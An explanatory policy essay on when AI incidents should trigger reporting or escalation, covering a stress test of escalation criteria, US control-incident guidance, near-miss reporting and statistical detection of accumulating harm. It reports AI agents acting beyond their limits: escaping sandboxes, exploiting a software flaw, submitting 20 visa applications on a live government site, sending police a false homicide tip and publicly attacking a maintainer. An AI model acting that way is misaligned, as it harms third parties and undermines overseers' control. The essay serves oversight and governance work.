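The paper expresses only low to medium confidence that AI was a cause of the Moltbook incident, because it resembled an ordinary data breach, but that was enough to continue the assessment. The case was within scope, met none of the immediate triggers and matched no earlier incident. The paper rates the privacy harm and financial risk at level 2 to 3, because Moltbook secured the database within hours, and finds no cross-border spread or irreversible harm with effects abroad. The case led to an alert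 under the near-miss criterion, because a thief could have caused harm at level 4 or 5 and other agent platforms might have the same weakness. In a variant where thieves use the tokens to make payments, the case escalates on severity.

That alert assumes that nobody else found the database before Wiz did, which could not be checked without Moltbook's access logs. If someone had, this "near miss" might have been a severe incident.

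### Two condemned cases that scored below level 4

In early 2026, thousands of people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent. At the peak, it generated about 6,700 of these images an hour. The research group AI Forensics found that nearly 10 percent of the content it recovered depicted minors. The other widely condemned case is the psychological harm associated with chatbots, including reported deaths and hospitalisations. Gomez and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's published figures that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors such as psychosis or mania.

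In the main analysis, neither case reached level 4 in any category. The scale defines level 4 by tangible outcomes, which do not include distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Both cases scored level 3 in several categories, but the rule applies to one category at a time, so five scores of 3 count for no more than one. The scale also does not account for who the victims are. Harm to a child therefore received the same score as harm to an adult, although the law treats such images of children very differently.

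Both cases escalated anyway because the harm crossed borders. A national regulator or a company would not normally have a cross-border criterion, and would have missed both if it relied on the severity scale alone. The cross-border finding was also weak for psychological harm, because most of the documented deaths and hospitalisations came from US reporting, and harm elsewhere was inferred from the models' worldwide use.

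The scores also vary within the paper. Its appendix gives psychological harm an aggregate severity of 4, citing the deaths and hospitalisations, which contradicts the main analysis. It gives the Grok images an aggregate severity of 3, but the discussion section puts them at 4 to 5. The same team, using the same scale, therefore gave each case one score that would trigger escalation and one that would not. This inconsistency makes the individual results less reliable, but it is good evidence for the paper's claim that the scale does not work for this kind of harm.

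### Why triggers depend on definitions and data

Gomez and colleagues mainly conclude that better triggers are not enough. A trigger also needs definitions of what counts as one incident, which harms matter and how to score them. It needs data too, so that someone can tell when its condition has been met.

The EU AI Act's category for breaches of fundamental-rights law shows why a legal definition is hard for a developer to use as a trigger. Someone first has to list the relevant legal duties, decide what would breach each one and identify signs of a breach that would appear in the developer's records. Nobody can do all this in the days after an incident, so one recommendation is to agree on measurable proxies for a breach beforehand.

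Incident data is limited partly because developers, who are usually the only ones able to see the early signs, reportedly also have the least institutional incentive to disclose them. Outsiders who could judge the harm often don't know about the event that caused it. Some patterns become visible only when several companies pool their data, which would require shared definitions and agreements to exchange it.

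Pooling would not have been enough to reveal the Russian campaign, because three of the four linked incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems. In that campaign, a network of more than 280 websites published pro-Kremlin disinformation for AI companies to pick up as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten major chatbots repeated the network's narratives 33 percent of the time. Intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors connected the incidents months or years later. By then, the 30- to 90-day limits for linking incidents could have expired, and the criteria provide no way to reopen them. These incidents were grouped in hindsight, and an assessor at the time might not have been able to link them.

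The long paper describes three design patterns that lead to missed cases, as do Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary for general readers. The team's shorter paper, *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, adds the last one below:

- The rule requires confirmed harm. A developer may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but never find out what the thief did with them.
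- The rule assesses each incident separately. One fake image may seem minor, while millions of them do not.
- The threshold is a legal concept that nobody can test quickly, such as an infringement of fundamental rights.
- The rule assumes separate events, so it cannot handle a standing condition, the continuous and widely spread harm described earlier.

In the stress test, the Grok and psychological-harm cases provide direct evidence about separate assessment and standing conditions. The test gives weaker support to the claim about confirmed harm, which relies more on the wording of the laws because none of the ten incidents met an immediate trigger as it happened. Only a hypothetical version of the ricin case, in which an AI system helped make the poison, met one.

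The closest real case to a control incident involved a coding agent that researched a software maintainer and published a blog post accusing him of bias after he rejected its contribution. The paper concludes that the immediate trigger for loss of control did not apply because the developer could still intervene. But nobody had identified the agent's operator or its underlying model, so it is hard to see the basis for that conclusion.

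The breach of Hugging Face three months later would have been a better test, and the result would have depended on which of the paper's two wordings the assessor used. The executive summary recommends escalation when a system "has evaded the control" of its developer. The full criterion applies only if the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene or shut the system down. Models that had escaped their sandbox but that OpenAI could still switch off would meet the summary's wording but not the full criterion.

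### How much ten cases can show

Ten cases are enough to find faults in the criteria, but not to estimate how often they fail. The test used only notable incidents and no sample of routine ones, so it gives almost no information about false alarms. A framework that escalated every trivial complaint could have done just as well on the five cases that escalated.

The results also could not be compared with an independent right answer. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and scored them. The team acknowledges that other assessors might have judged the incidents differently, and it recommends repeating the exercise with policymakers, developers and the public. A simple first step would be to have two groups score the same incidents separately and report how often they agree.

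Two of the discards show how much depended on judgement. In the ricin case, the authors did not know whether the accused had used AI. Their own rule is to keep such uncertain cases open while someone seeks more evidence, but they discarded this one and then asked whether the framework needed a "hold for investigation" status. In the military case, they applied an exclusion that the written criteria do not contain. They estimated the severity at level 5, the highest of the ten, so under the criteria as written the case would have escalated. (The Israeli military disputes the reports about how it used these systems.)

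The framework's international purpose also limits how far the results apply to other decisions. According to Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI had closed the school shooter's account for violent activity before the attack but did not alert the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold. An international body could reasonably discard that case, but it may be the most useful of the ten for a company deciding when its staff should pass on a warning.

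### What makes a threshold credible

These failures suggest four conditions for a credible threshold. First, it has to be measurable, meaning that two people with the same evidence would reach the same answer. Level 4 on the severity scale fails this condition for psychological harm, as the paper's own scores show. A measurable threshold can be a yes-or-no condition instead of a number, such as "someone outside the company has copied the model's weights", which an engineer can often check.

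Someone with a duty to act must also be able to tell when the threshold has been crossed. SB 53 fails this test for stolen model weights because it counts the theft only if it leads to injury. The developer may know about the theft and a hospital may know about the injuries, but possibly nobody knows about both. The EU Code of Practice avoids this problem by covering the theft whether or not anyone is injured.

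A credible threshold is also hard to avoid by relabelling. In the invented chatbot case, 58 reports remained after staff merged duplicates. With a slightly looser definition of a duplicate, they might have counted 49 without anyone lying, which is just under the threshold, and the head of safety would never have heard about it. Similarly, a company could plausibly call the Moltbook case a data breach and leave it out of its AI incident reports. A firm can also split one incident into several if the threshold applies to each one separately. Fixed counting rules would make this harder, as would letting an outsider check a sample of the merged or excluded reports.

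Finally, crossing the threshold has to lead to a stated action by a named person or body. The chatbot company's rule for alerting the head of safety does this. The framework of Gomez and colleagues is weaker here because it classifies cases for escalation without yet specifying which institution would receive them or what that institution would have to do.

SB 53's threshold of more than 50 people is easy to measure and leads to a report, but the law's definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach. A threshold can meet all four conditions and still exclude incidents it should cover. Whoever sets it also has to decide how much harm is acceptable.

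### Who should set thresholds

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should make that decision. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford jointly ran the survey in September and October 2024. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

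| Statement | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies should both set them | −0.03 |
| Panels of stakeholders should set them | 1.08 |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds them | 1.28 |
| AI companies themselves should check | 0.79 |

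The respondents rated outside verification highest in the survey. Next was the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also worried that companies might downplay risks to stay under a limit (1.44), and they expected thresholds to suffer from Goodhart's law (1.20), the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. These concerns fit the concern about relabelling. The respondents showed much less support for numerical thresholds (0.62).

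The respondents largely agreed that companies should tell others when a system exceeds a threshold, though those from the private sector were less enthusiastic. Private-sector respondents gave an average score of 0.5 to notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 from everyone else. The respondents agreed less on what else a company should do, except about "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards, where they favoured pausing development (1.27).

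The survey is better evidence of which arrangements experts would trust than of which ones work. It collected opinions two years ago, mostly about the properties of models rather than incidents after release. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that they are.

The earlier paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave governments a larger role, calling regulators "the most legitimate actors" to decide how much risk is acceptable. At the time, AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds, but apparently none had stated what likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Other industries do state this, including the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per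 year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues wanted similar limits for AI, but thought that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide anything by themselves. They also warned that such limits could encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They proposed using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, which are easier to check, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The survey's respondents were similarly cautious, and their average answer on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release was exactly zero.

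The two positions are compatible if a panel advises and a regulator decides. Koessler and colleagues' method would also work for released systems, where incidents provide evidence that did not exist before release. A regulator could set an acceptable rate of serious harm, and a company could convert it into a weekly number of reports that its staff can count. The conversion would require the company to estimate how many cases go unreported. An outsider should check that estimate, because a company that assumes nearly every case is reported can justify a higher threshold.

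## Triggers that do not wait for confirmed harm

A weekly count of harm reports can cross its threshold only after people have been hurt. For some failures that is too late, so the trigger has to be a warning sign, such as a stolen model or an agent that has left its test environment.

One reason to act before harm is confirmed is that harm can happen quickly. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, notes that a cyberattack could bring down an electricity grid within hours, while California law gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. The worst outcomes would also be severe and irreversible. Ortega compares frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, where the worst events could kill thousands of people within months.

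Another reason is that often no single party sees both the cause and the effect, so a rule that requires confirmed harm can't apply until someone connects them. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. At first, the police had the tip but presumably didn't know that an AI model had written it, and Anthropic hadn't noticed what its model had done. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October.

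The case for acting early is strongest when all of these reasons apply, as they do to the theft of a dangerous model's weights. It is weaker when a company can undo most of the harm by restoring an earlier version.

### The World Health Organization's decision instrument

Governments faced a similar problem with epidemics, since an outbreak may spread abroad while a country waits to understand it. The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, address this with a flow chart in Annex 2 called the decision instrument. National officials use it to decide whether to notify the World Health Organization (WHO).

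Four diseases require no judgement. A country must notify the WHO of even one case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) or human influenza of a new subtype. For a second group, which includes cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, officials must always work through four questions. They must do the same for any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows its cause. The questions are whether:

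1. the event's impact on public health is serious;
2. the event is unusual or unexpected;
3. there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries;
4. there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

If the answer to at least two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The regulations allow national authorities up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so the WHO should hear within about three days. If fewer than two answers are yes, officials reassess the event as they learn more.

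Suppose a dozen people in one town develop severe pneumonia and test negative for every known cause. The event is serious and unexpected, so the country must notify the WHO, even though it has no diagnosis and no evidence of spread. The threshold for notification can be low because the WHO's director-general decides separately, with advice from a committee of experts, whether to declare an emergency.

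Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested how consistently officials use the instrument. They gave ten fictitious events to the national offices responsible for notification, and 142 offices responded. For events that an expert panel considered notifiable, typically about four in five offices agreed. For the other events, only about half agreed that no notification was necessary. The instrument therefore seems to identify most notifiable events but also to prompt many unnecessary notifications.

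Governments may also be slow to use a good instrument. The WHO learned of the first known cluster of COVID-19 on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and had to ask China for details. The International Health Regulations allow the WHO to act on information from unofficial sources and to ask a government to verify it. An AI scheme would need the same power, because companies also have reasons to delay.

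### What a similar list for AI would contain

An AI version could keep the same structure. The list of events that a developer must always report, even if nobody is known to have been hurt, might be short:

- someone outside the developer has copied a frontier model's weights without permission;
- a model has given a user expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
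- an agent has entered another organisation's systems without permission;
- an operator cannot confirm that it is able to stop an agent, or any copy the agent has made of itself.

Most of these resemble the immediate triggers in the stress test by Gomez and colleagues. The item about entering another organisation's systems is broader and would have covered the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of injury, deception or a higher risk of catastrophe.

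For everything else, a developer would work through adapted questions. The table applies them to the hypothetical chatbot, whose weekly reports about self-harm rose from 40 to 70 after an update.

| WHO question | Possible AI version | Answer for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the impact serious? | Could the harm be severe or hard to reverse? | Yes, three reports describe suicide attempts |
| Is the event unexpected? | Is the behaviour new, or more common than before? | Yes, reports have risen sharply |
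| Could it spread to other countries? | Could the same fault affect other products or developers? | Unknown |
| Might other countries restrict travel or trade? | Might customers or governments restrict the system on their own? | Not yet |

Two answers are yes, so the company would notify a regulator within 24 hours of its assessment, well before any review body had decided whether the update was the cause.

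The question about severity is less useful for AI systems than for diseases. A chatbot with several million users will have some conversations about suicide every week, so the answer will nearly always be yes. The result then depends on whether the week is unusual, which the company can judge only if it knows what an ordinary week looks like.

Ortega instead proposes basing the list of triggers on a "national security case" that the developer would write before release. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose unacceptable national security risks. One claim might be that the model cannot help a particular kind of attacker carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim would be an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If a user with little training got substantial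 help from the model with such an attack, the developer would have to report it even if the attack failed.

This definition adapts to each model. It also includes near misses, as do reporting rules in nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, according to Ortega. But the developer writes the claims, and vague claims are hard to weaken. The proposal also covers only publicly available models, while the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test. A regulator could reduce both problems by applying a fixed list of triggers from the start of testing and having an outsider check the claims for vagueness.

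### Control incidents and near misses in US guidance

In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains definitions that do not depend on harm. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies note that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

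The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. Besides hacking, the agencies' examples include agents that move physical machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation.

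A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". If an agent finds an unguarded route to the internet and an engineer happens to end the test before the agent uses it, that is a fairly clear near miss. An agent that tries a forbidden connection and is blocked by a firewall is harder to classify. The OECD's experts could not objectively define where near misses begin, and "reasonably foreseeable" doesn't define it either.

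The agencies recommend that operators build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity when they detect either kind of event. A near miss is therefore enough reason to stop an agent, though separate conditions apply to restarting it.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. It also excludes a model that someone deliberately built or altered to misbehave on a signal. The agencies explain that the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. Cybersecurity practice already deals with attackers, and the remedies differ. A company hit by prompt injection has to keep out hostile text, while a company whose agent ignored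 a limit on its own has to examine the agent's training, instructions and permissions.

The exclusion makes sense for classifying an incident after the investigation is finished, but it is a poor basis for deciding which events to report at the start. On the first day, an operator may know only that its agent is somewhere it shouldn't be. Finding out whether the agent was following instructions on a web page could take weeks, and a company that would rather not report could spend those weeks looking for an attacker. The WHO's instrument avoids this problem by covering events of unknown cause. An AI rule could likewise require a report of any serious breach of limits and leave it until later to establish who instructed the agent.

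The guidance has no common severity scale. The agencies ask each organisation to establish its own scoring for incidents and near misses, and they list "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work, probably because nobody yet knows how to combine the parts of such a score. They name two factors, what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and one can be serious when the other is minor. An agent might defeat several safeguards and then do nothing, or make one trivial mistake that shuts down a hospital's computers. In the stress test, one team gave the same case different scores. The drawback of waiting for a common scale is that each company decides for now how serious its own incidents are.

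### The 20 visa applications

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a week before the guidance, described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool.

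The sensitive form was a US visa application. Hoefer writes that Anthropic had given a model a practice copy to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It submitted 20 incomplete applications this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August, and reports that the department had processed none of them when the problem came to light. The department said its systems were never compromised.

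The incident clearly meets most of the definition of a control incident. The model was acting as an agent, and neither Anthropic nor an attacker had told it to use the live form. The practice copy implicitly limited the task, and implicit limits count even if nobody had expressly forbidden real websites. The definition also doesn't require harm.

That leaves the word "significant", which the definition doesn't explain. The model repeatedly put false applications into a live government process, which suggests its actions were significant, but the applications were incomplete and had no known effect. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident, and that is the better reading, since the definition says an incident need not affect anyone outside. If the actions were not significant, the episode would still be a near miss, because it was easy to foresee that an official might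 process one of the applications.

SB 53 would almost certainly not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. Anthropic still briefed the White House and notified each agency involved in its cases. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September. That judgement may well be right, but outsiders had no common scale for checking it.

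The dates are the best argument for treating such an event as a trigger. If Anthropic had caught the single application in May and fixed the test, it could probably have prevented the 19 in August. It has since revised its evaluations. A rule about near misses works only if the company's monitoring detects them.

According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems. Hoefer adds that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The definitions in the voluntary guidance may matter most as a basis for that process.

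### Objections to reporting near misses

The most obvious objection to these triggers is the number of incidents they could cover. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Including near misses would increase the total.

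Aviation suggests that the volume of reports is manageable. Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports of close calls from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It typically receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, or more than 270 a day. If AI companies had 2,000 escapes in three months, that would be about 22 a day across the industry. NASA's analysts read every report, pass urgent hazards to the aviation authorities and fully analyze only some reports. An AI agency could do the same, and could accept one report for a group of near misses with the same cause.

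Reporting is somewhat harder for AI than this comparison suggests, because a pilot's report is a short account by someone who was there, while an agent may leave a very long log that no human has read. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in testing because there is so much data. After a log is flagged, someone still has to turn it into a useful report.

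Aviation offers mixed evidence on whether near-miss reports prevent accidents. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no effective system for warning pilots at other airlines. This failure helped persuade the government to create the NASA reporting system.

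Near-miss data did not prevent the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board later found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they had been much closer. Nobody had acted adequately on the data, although it was available. It is also hard to say how much the NASA system has contributed to the long fall in airline deaths, because aircraft, training and collision warnings improved over the same period. Because reports are voluntary, a rise in their number may mean only that people have become more willing to report.

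Aviation therefore gives good reason to collect reports of near misses, share them between companies, and follow up on them. An agency that receives reports needs staff who look for repeated causes and someone who must respond to what they find.

Disclosure is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show exactly what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. This helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but also a plaintiff or prosecutor. Reports can also reveal weaknesses in other organisations' systems, which is partly why Anthropic withheld the names of those affected by its models.

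NASA protects people who report near misses by removing names and identifying details from their reports, and by acting as an intermediary between them and the regulator that could punish them. Removing names would work less well for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a description of the model or the test might identify one. Legal protection for those who report would help more. The Frontier Model Forum suggests another option by distinguishing formal reporting from information sharing, a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments for learning. Companies could use information sharing for most near misses and reserve formal reports for incidents and the most serious near misses. But sharing near misses only with other developers does nothing for public oversight, so the government should at least receive the same information. NIST still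 lists the sharing of incident information as an area for future work.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves third parties harmed by agents dangerously exposed. One of its ten practices does concern coordination with affected parties, and another asks companies to give affected third parties a way to report incidents. But all of this is voluntary, and the agencies wrote the guidance mainly for the companies that run the agents.

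A reporting channel is also of little use to people who don't know that an AI agent was involved, or whose agent it was. The Philadelphia police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip, but they could hardly have reported it to Anthropic themselves. If agents had to identify their operator whenever they submitted a form or contacted a stranger, the recipient would at least know whom to notify.

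## Statistical triggers for harm that accumulates

A rule about near misses needs an identifiable event, such as an agent entering another company's network. A standing condition, the continuous and widespread harm that Gomez and colleagues describe, involves no such event, so a company can detect it only by counting cases. The company then needs a rule for telling a real change in the count from chance. Drug regulators and vaccine monitors have used such rules for decades. The mathematics can be applied to AI fairly easily, but getting good enough data is much harder.

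### Harm that shows only in totals

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week. The last column below applies those estimates to 800 million weekly users, the round figure that *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites for ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of users |
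|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users belong in more than one row. Gomez and colleagues include suicidal ideation in the 0.07 percent, but OpenAI measured suicide risk separately and found about twice as many users.

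None of the rows measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some people have psychotic episodes whether or not they use a chatbot, and some may get useful help from the chatbot. A more useful figure for a trigger would be how often ChatGPT responds badly to these users. OpenAI estimates that an update to its GPT-5 model cut such responses by 65 percent in difficult mental health conversations, but it did not publish the rate in ordinary use. The rate could have fallen from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent.

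Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for a subtler harm that they call disempowerment. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could distort the user's beliefs, leave them with value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values. The researchers had Claude models rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of them, or about 1 in 1,300. This was typically because Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. Anthropic gives lower rates for value judgements (about 1 in 2,100) and actions (about 1 in 6,000). At 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

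Some of this potential also appeared to have turned into harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent the user seemed to have acted in a way that did not fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to tell it.

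Complaints would be a poor way to detect this harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got more approval than average. Users who appeared to have acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

The peak figure of about 6,700 Grok images an hour comes from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher who counted what Grok posted on the social network X over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026. The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) reports that her count covered "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images, and that the other leading sites for such content averaged 79 an hour. A difference that large is obvious without a statistical test. The tests are useful for smaller changes, like the rise from 40 to 70 weekly reports in the invented chatbot case.

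### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. One of their standard tools, the proportional reporting ratio, avoids the problem by comparing shares of reports:

ratio = (share of this product's reports that concern the harm) ÷ (share of other products' reports that concern the harm)

Suppose a regulator collects complaints about chatbots.

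| | Reports of self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot under review | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other chatbots | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The ratio is 3. A common screening rule in drug safety flags a product for closer examination if the ratio is at least 2, the chi-squared statistic is at least 4 and there are at least three cases. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the two shares were equal. In that case, the chatbot would have about 12 self-harm reports instead of 30. Chi-squared is about 31, so the chatbot easily meets all three conditions.

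The minimum number of cases matters for small products. If a new chatbot has 50 reports and two are about self-harm, the ratio is 4 and chi-squared is about 4.5. Without the minimum, those two reports would be enough to flag the chatbot.

A flag is only a reason to look more closely. A ratio of 3 doesn't mean that the chatbot is three times as dangerous, because the calculation doesn't account for how many people use it or how many of them report harm. The ratio can also hide a problem. If a pricing change leads to 2,000 billing complaints about the chatbot, the same 30 self-harm reports are now 30 out of 3,000, and the ratio drops to 1. If every developer makes its chatbot more flattering in the same year, each chatbot's ratio may stay close to 1 while the harm from all of them increases.

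### Looking at the data every week

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if someone applies it once and nothing has changed. A company that watches its reports will apply it repeatedly. After five equally spaced looks at accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent. (It would be about 23 percent if the looks were independent, but each one includes the data from those before.) After 50 looks, or about a year of weekly checks, the chance is roughly a third.

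Medical trials have the same problem, since their monitoring boards check the results several times before a trial ends. One solution is to use a stricter significance level at each check. With five planned checks, a level of about 1.6 percent each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent. But a company monitoring a chatbot doesn't know in advance how many times it will check.

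The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, has no fixed number of looks. It keeps a running score of how much better one explanation fits the data than another. Suppose the company expects E cases over some period if nothing has changed, and wants to know whether the rate has doubled. If cases follow a Poisson distribution, the probability of seeing n cases is proportional to Eⁿe⁻ᴱ at the normal rate and to (2E)ⁿe⁻²ᴱ at double the rate. Dividing the second by the first gives 2ⁿe⁻ᴱ, and the logarithm of that is the score:

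score = n × ln 2 − E

Each case adds 0.693 to the score, and each expected case subtracts 1. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches an upper limit, which depends on the error rates it will accept. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 20 percent chance of missing a real doubling in the rate of cases, the limit is ln(0.80 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.77. If the company expected five cases, it raises the alarm at 12 cases (a score of 3.32) but not at 11 (2.62).

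There is also a lower limit, ln(0.20 ÷ 0.95), or about −1.56. With five cases expected, four or fewer would take the score below this limit, and the company could conclude that the rate had not doubled. The two error rates hold approximately no matter how often the company checks.

The choice of what to test for matters more than it might seem. In a test for a doubled rate, the score tends to rise only if cases run at least 44 percent above normal. A lasting 30 percent increase would push the score down, and the company would probably conclude that all was well. To look for an increase by some other factor r, the company can use the general formula:

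score = n × ln r − (r − 1) × E

The next table applies this to the invented chatbot, with 40 reports expected each week and a test for a 30 percent increase.

| Weeks since the update | Expected reports | Total that triggers an alarm | Weekly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 57 | 57 |
| 2 | 80 | 103 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 160 | 194 | 48.5 |
| 8 | 320 | 377 | 47.1 |

A smaller increase can still trigger an alarm if it lasts longer. If the update raised the true average to 52 reports a week, this test would usually detect it within about three weeks. The fixed threshold of 60 reports could easily miss it for a month, and the threshold of 50 would raise several false alarms a year.

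If the company keeps the test running through a long quiet period, the test can become slow to raise an alarm. Each ordinary week lowers the score by about 1.5, so after half a year it would be near −39, and a 30 percent increase would then take roughly another half-year to trigger an alarm. The company can restart the test at every update, which suits AI because the developer knows when each update went out. It can also reset the score to zero whenever the score turns negative. This catches changes with no known date, but a test that keeps resetting indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so the company has to choose the average number of years between false alarms.

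### Finding the groups that a system harms most

A company-wide total can look normal while one group of users is harmed far more often than others. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test for finding such groups from individual reports. The test compares a group's share of reports with its share of users. If men under 30 are 8 percent of users but 20 percent of those reporting harm, their share of reports is 2.5 times their share of users.

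A group could be over-represented only because it reports harm more readily, so the test needs an assumption about reporting. Dai and colleagues show that if a group is over-represented by a factor of at least β, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most b times the average, then its true risk is at least β ÷ b times the average. With a β of 1.75 and a b of 1.25, the group's risk is at least 40 percent above average.

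The preferred version of the test works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to profit only if the group is over-represented by more than β. With 29 groups and an accepted false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the test flags a group once its gambler has 290 times the original stake. If a group is not over-represented by more than β, the chance that it is ever flagged is at most 1 in 290. Across all 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 10 percent, however long the betting lasts.

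The team tried the method on reports to the main US database of vaccine side effects to see whether it would have revealed that COVID-19 vaccines cause more myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in young men. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. A quicker test with weaker guarantees would have flagged the men on 22 February, after 34 reports.

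The team got these impressive dates with hindsight, since later research had shown that myocarditis was the condition to look for. Dai and colleagues suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted the same search at the time. The test could have helped investigators decide where to look, but it could not alone have shown that the vaccine was responsible, because young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine.

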